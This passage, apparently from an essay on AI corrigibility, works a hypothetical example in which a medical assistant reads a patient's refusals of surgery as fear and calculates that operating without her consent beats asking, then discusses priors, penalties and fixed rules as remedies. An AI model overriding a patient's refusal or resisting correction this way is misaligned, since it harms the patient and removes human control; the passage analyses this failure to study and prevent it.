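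Esther refuses three very safe operations. The probability of three refusals is 0.1³ = 0.001 if her pain is mild and 0.9³ = 0.729 if she is afraid. The assistant now assigns a probability of 99.9% to the hypothesis that fear explains her refusals and an operation would be good for her. It also calculates that she would agree only one time in ten if it asked again, so it rates going ahead without her consent about ten times as good as asking. Each further refusal raises the probability it assigns to fear. Her real reason is that she believes it is wrong to gamble with her life. The assistant gave that reason a probability of zero at the start, so no number of answers can raise it.

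*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's similar finding that a machine with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within a framework designed to prevent this.

Including the true explanation helps, but slowly, because fear predicts almost the same answers as principle does. If the designers had given a principled refusal a starting probability of 1%, it would rise to only 2.7% after three refusals and about 80% after 50. The assistant could be cautious sooner if it treated some mistakes as very serious, though someone would still have to choose how serious. If operating on someone against her principles loses 1,000 points and a successful operation gains 10, a 2.7% chance of a principled objection is enough to stop the assistant from operating.

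*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the further problem that a machine unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one. It might keep questioning Clara to find out whether the utility of her illness is 0.85 or 0.90, even though she has no preference that would settle it.

A fixed rule depends less on the machine's theory of the person. *The Oversight Game* cites work by Nayebi (2025) in which a machine accepts correction because of a lexical priority, like the one in Esther's preferences, and doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want. A hospital could forbid its assistant to take any irreversible step a patient has refused, whatever the assistant infers about her reasons. This would protect Esther, but a patient who refused because of a misunderstanding would go untreated until someone explained the facts to her. The rule also wouldn't help Ron, who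 asks for the wrong drug.
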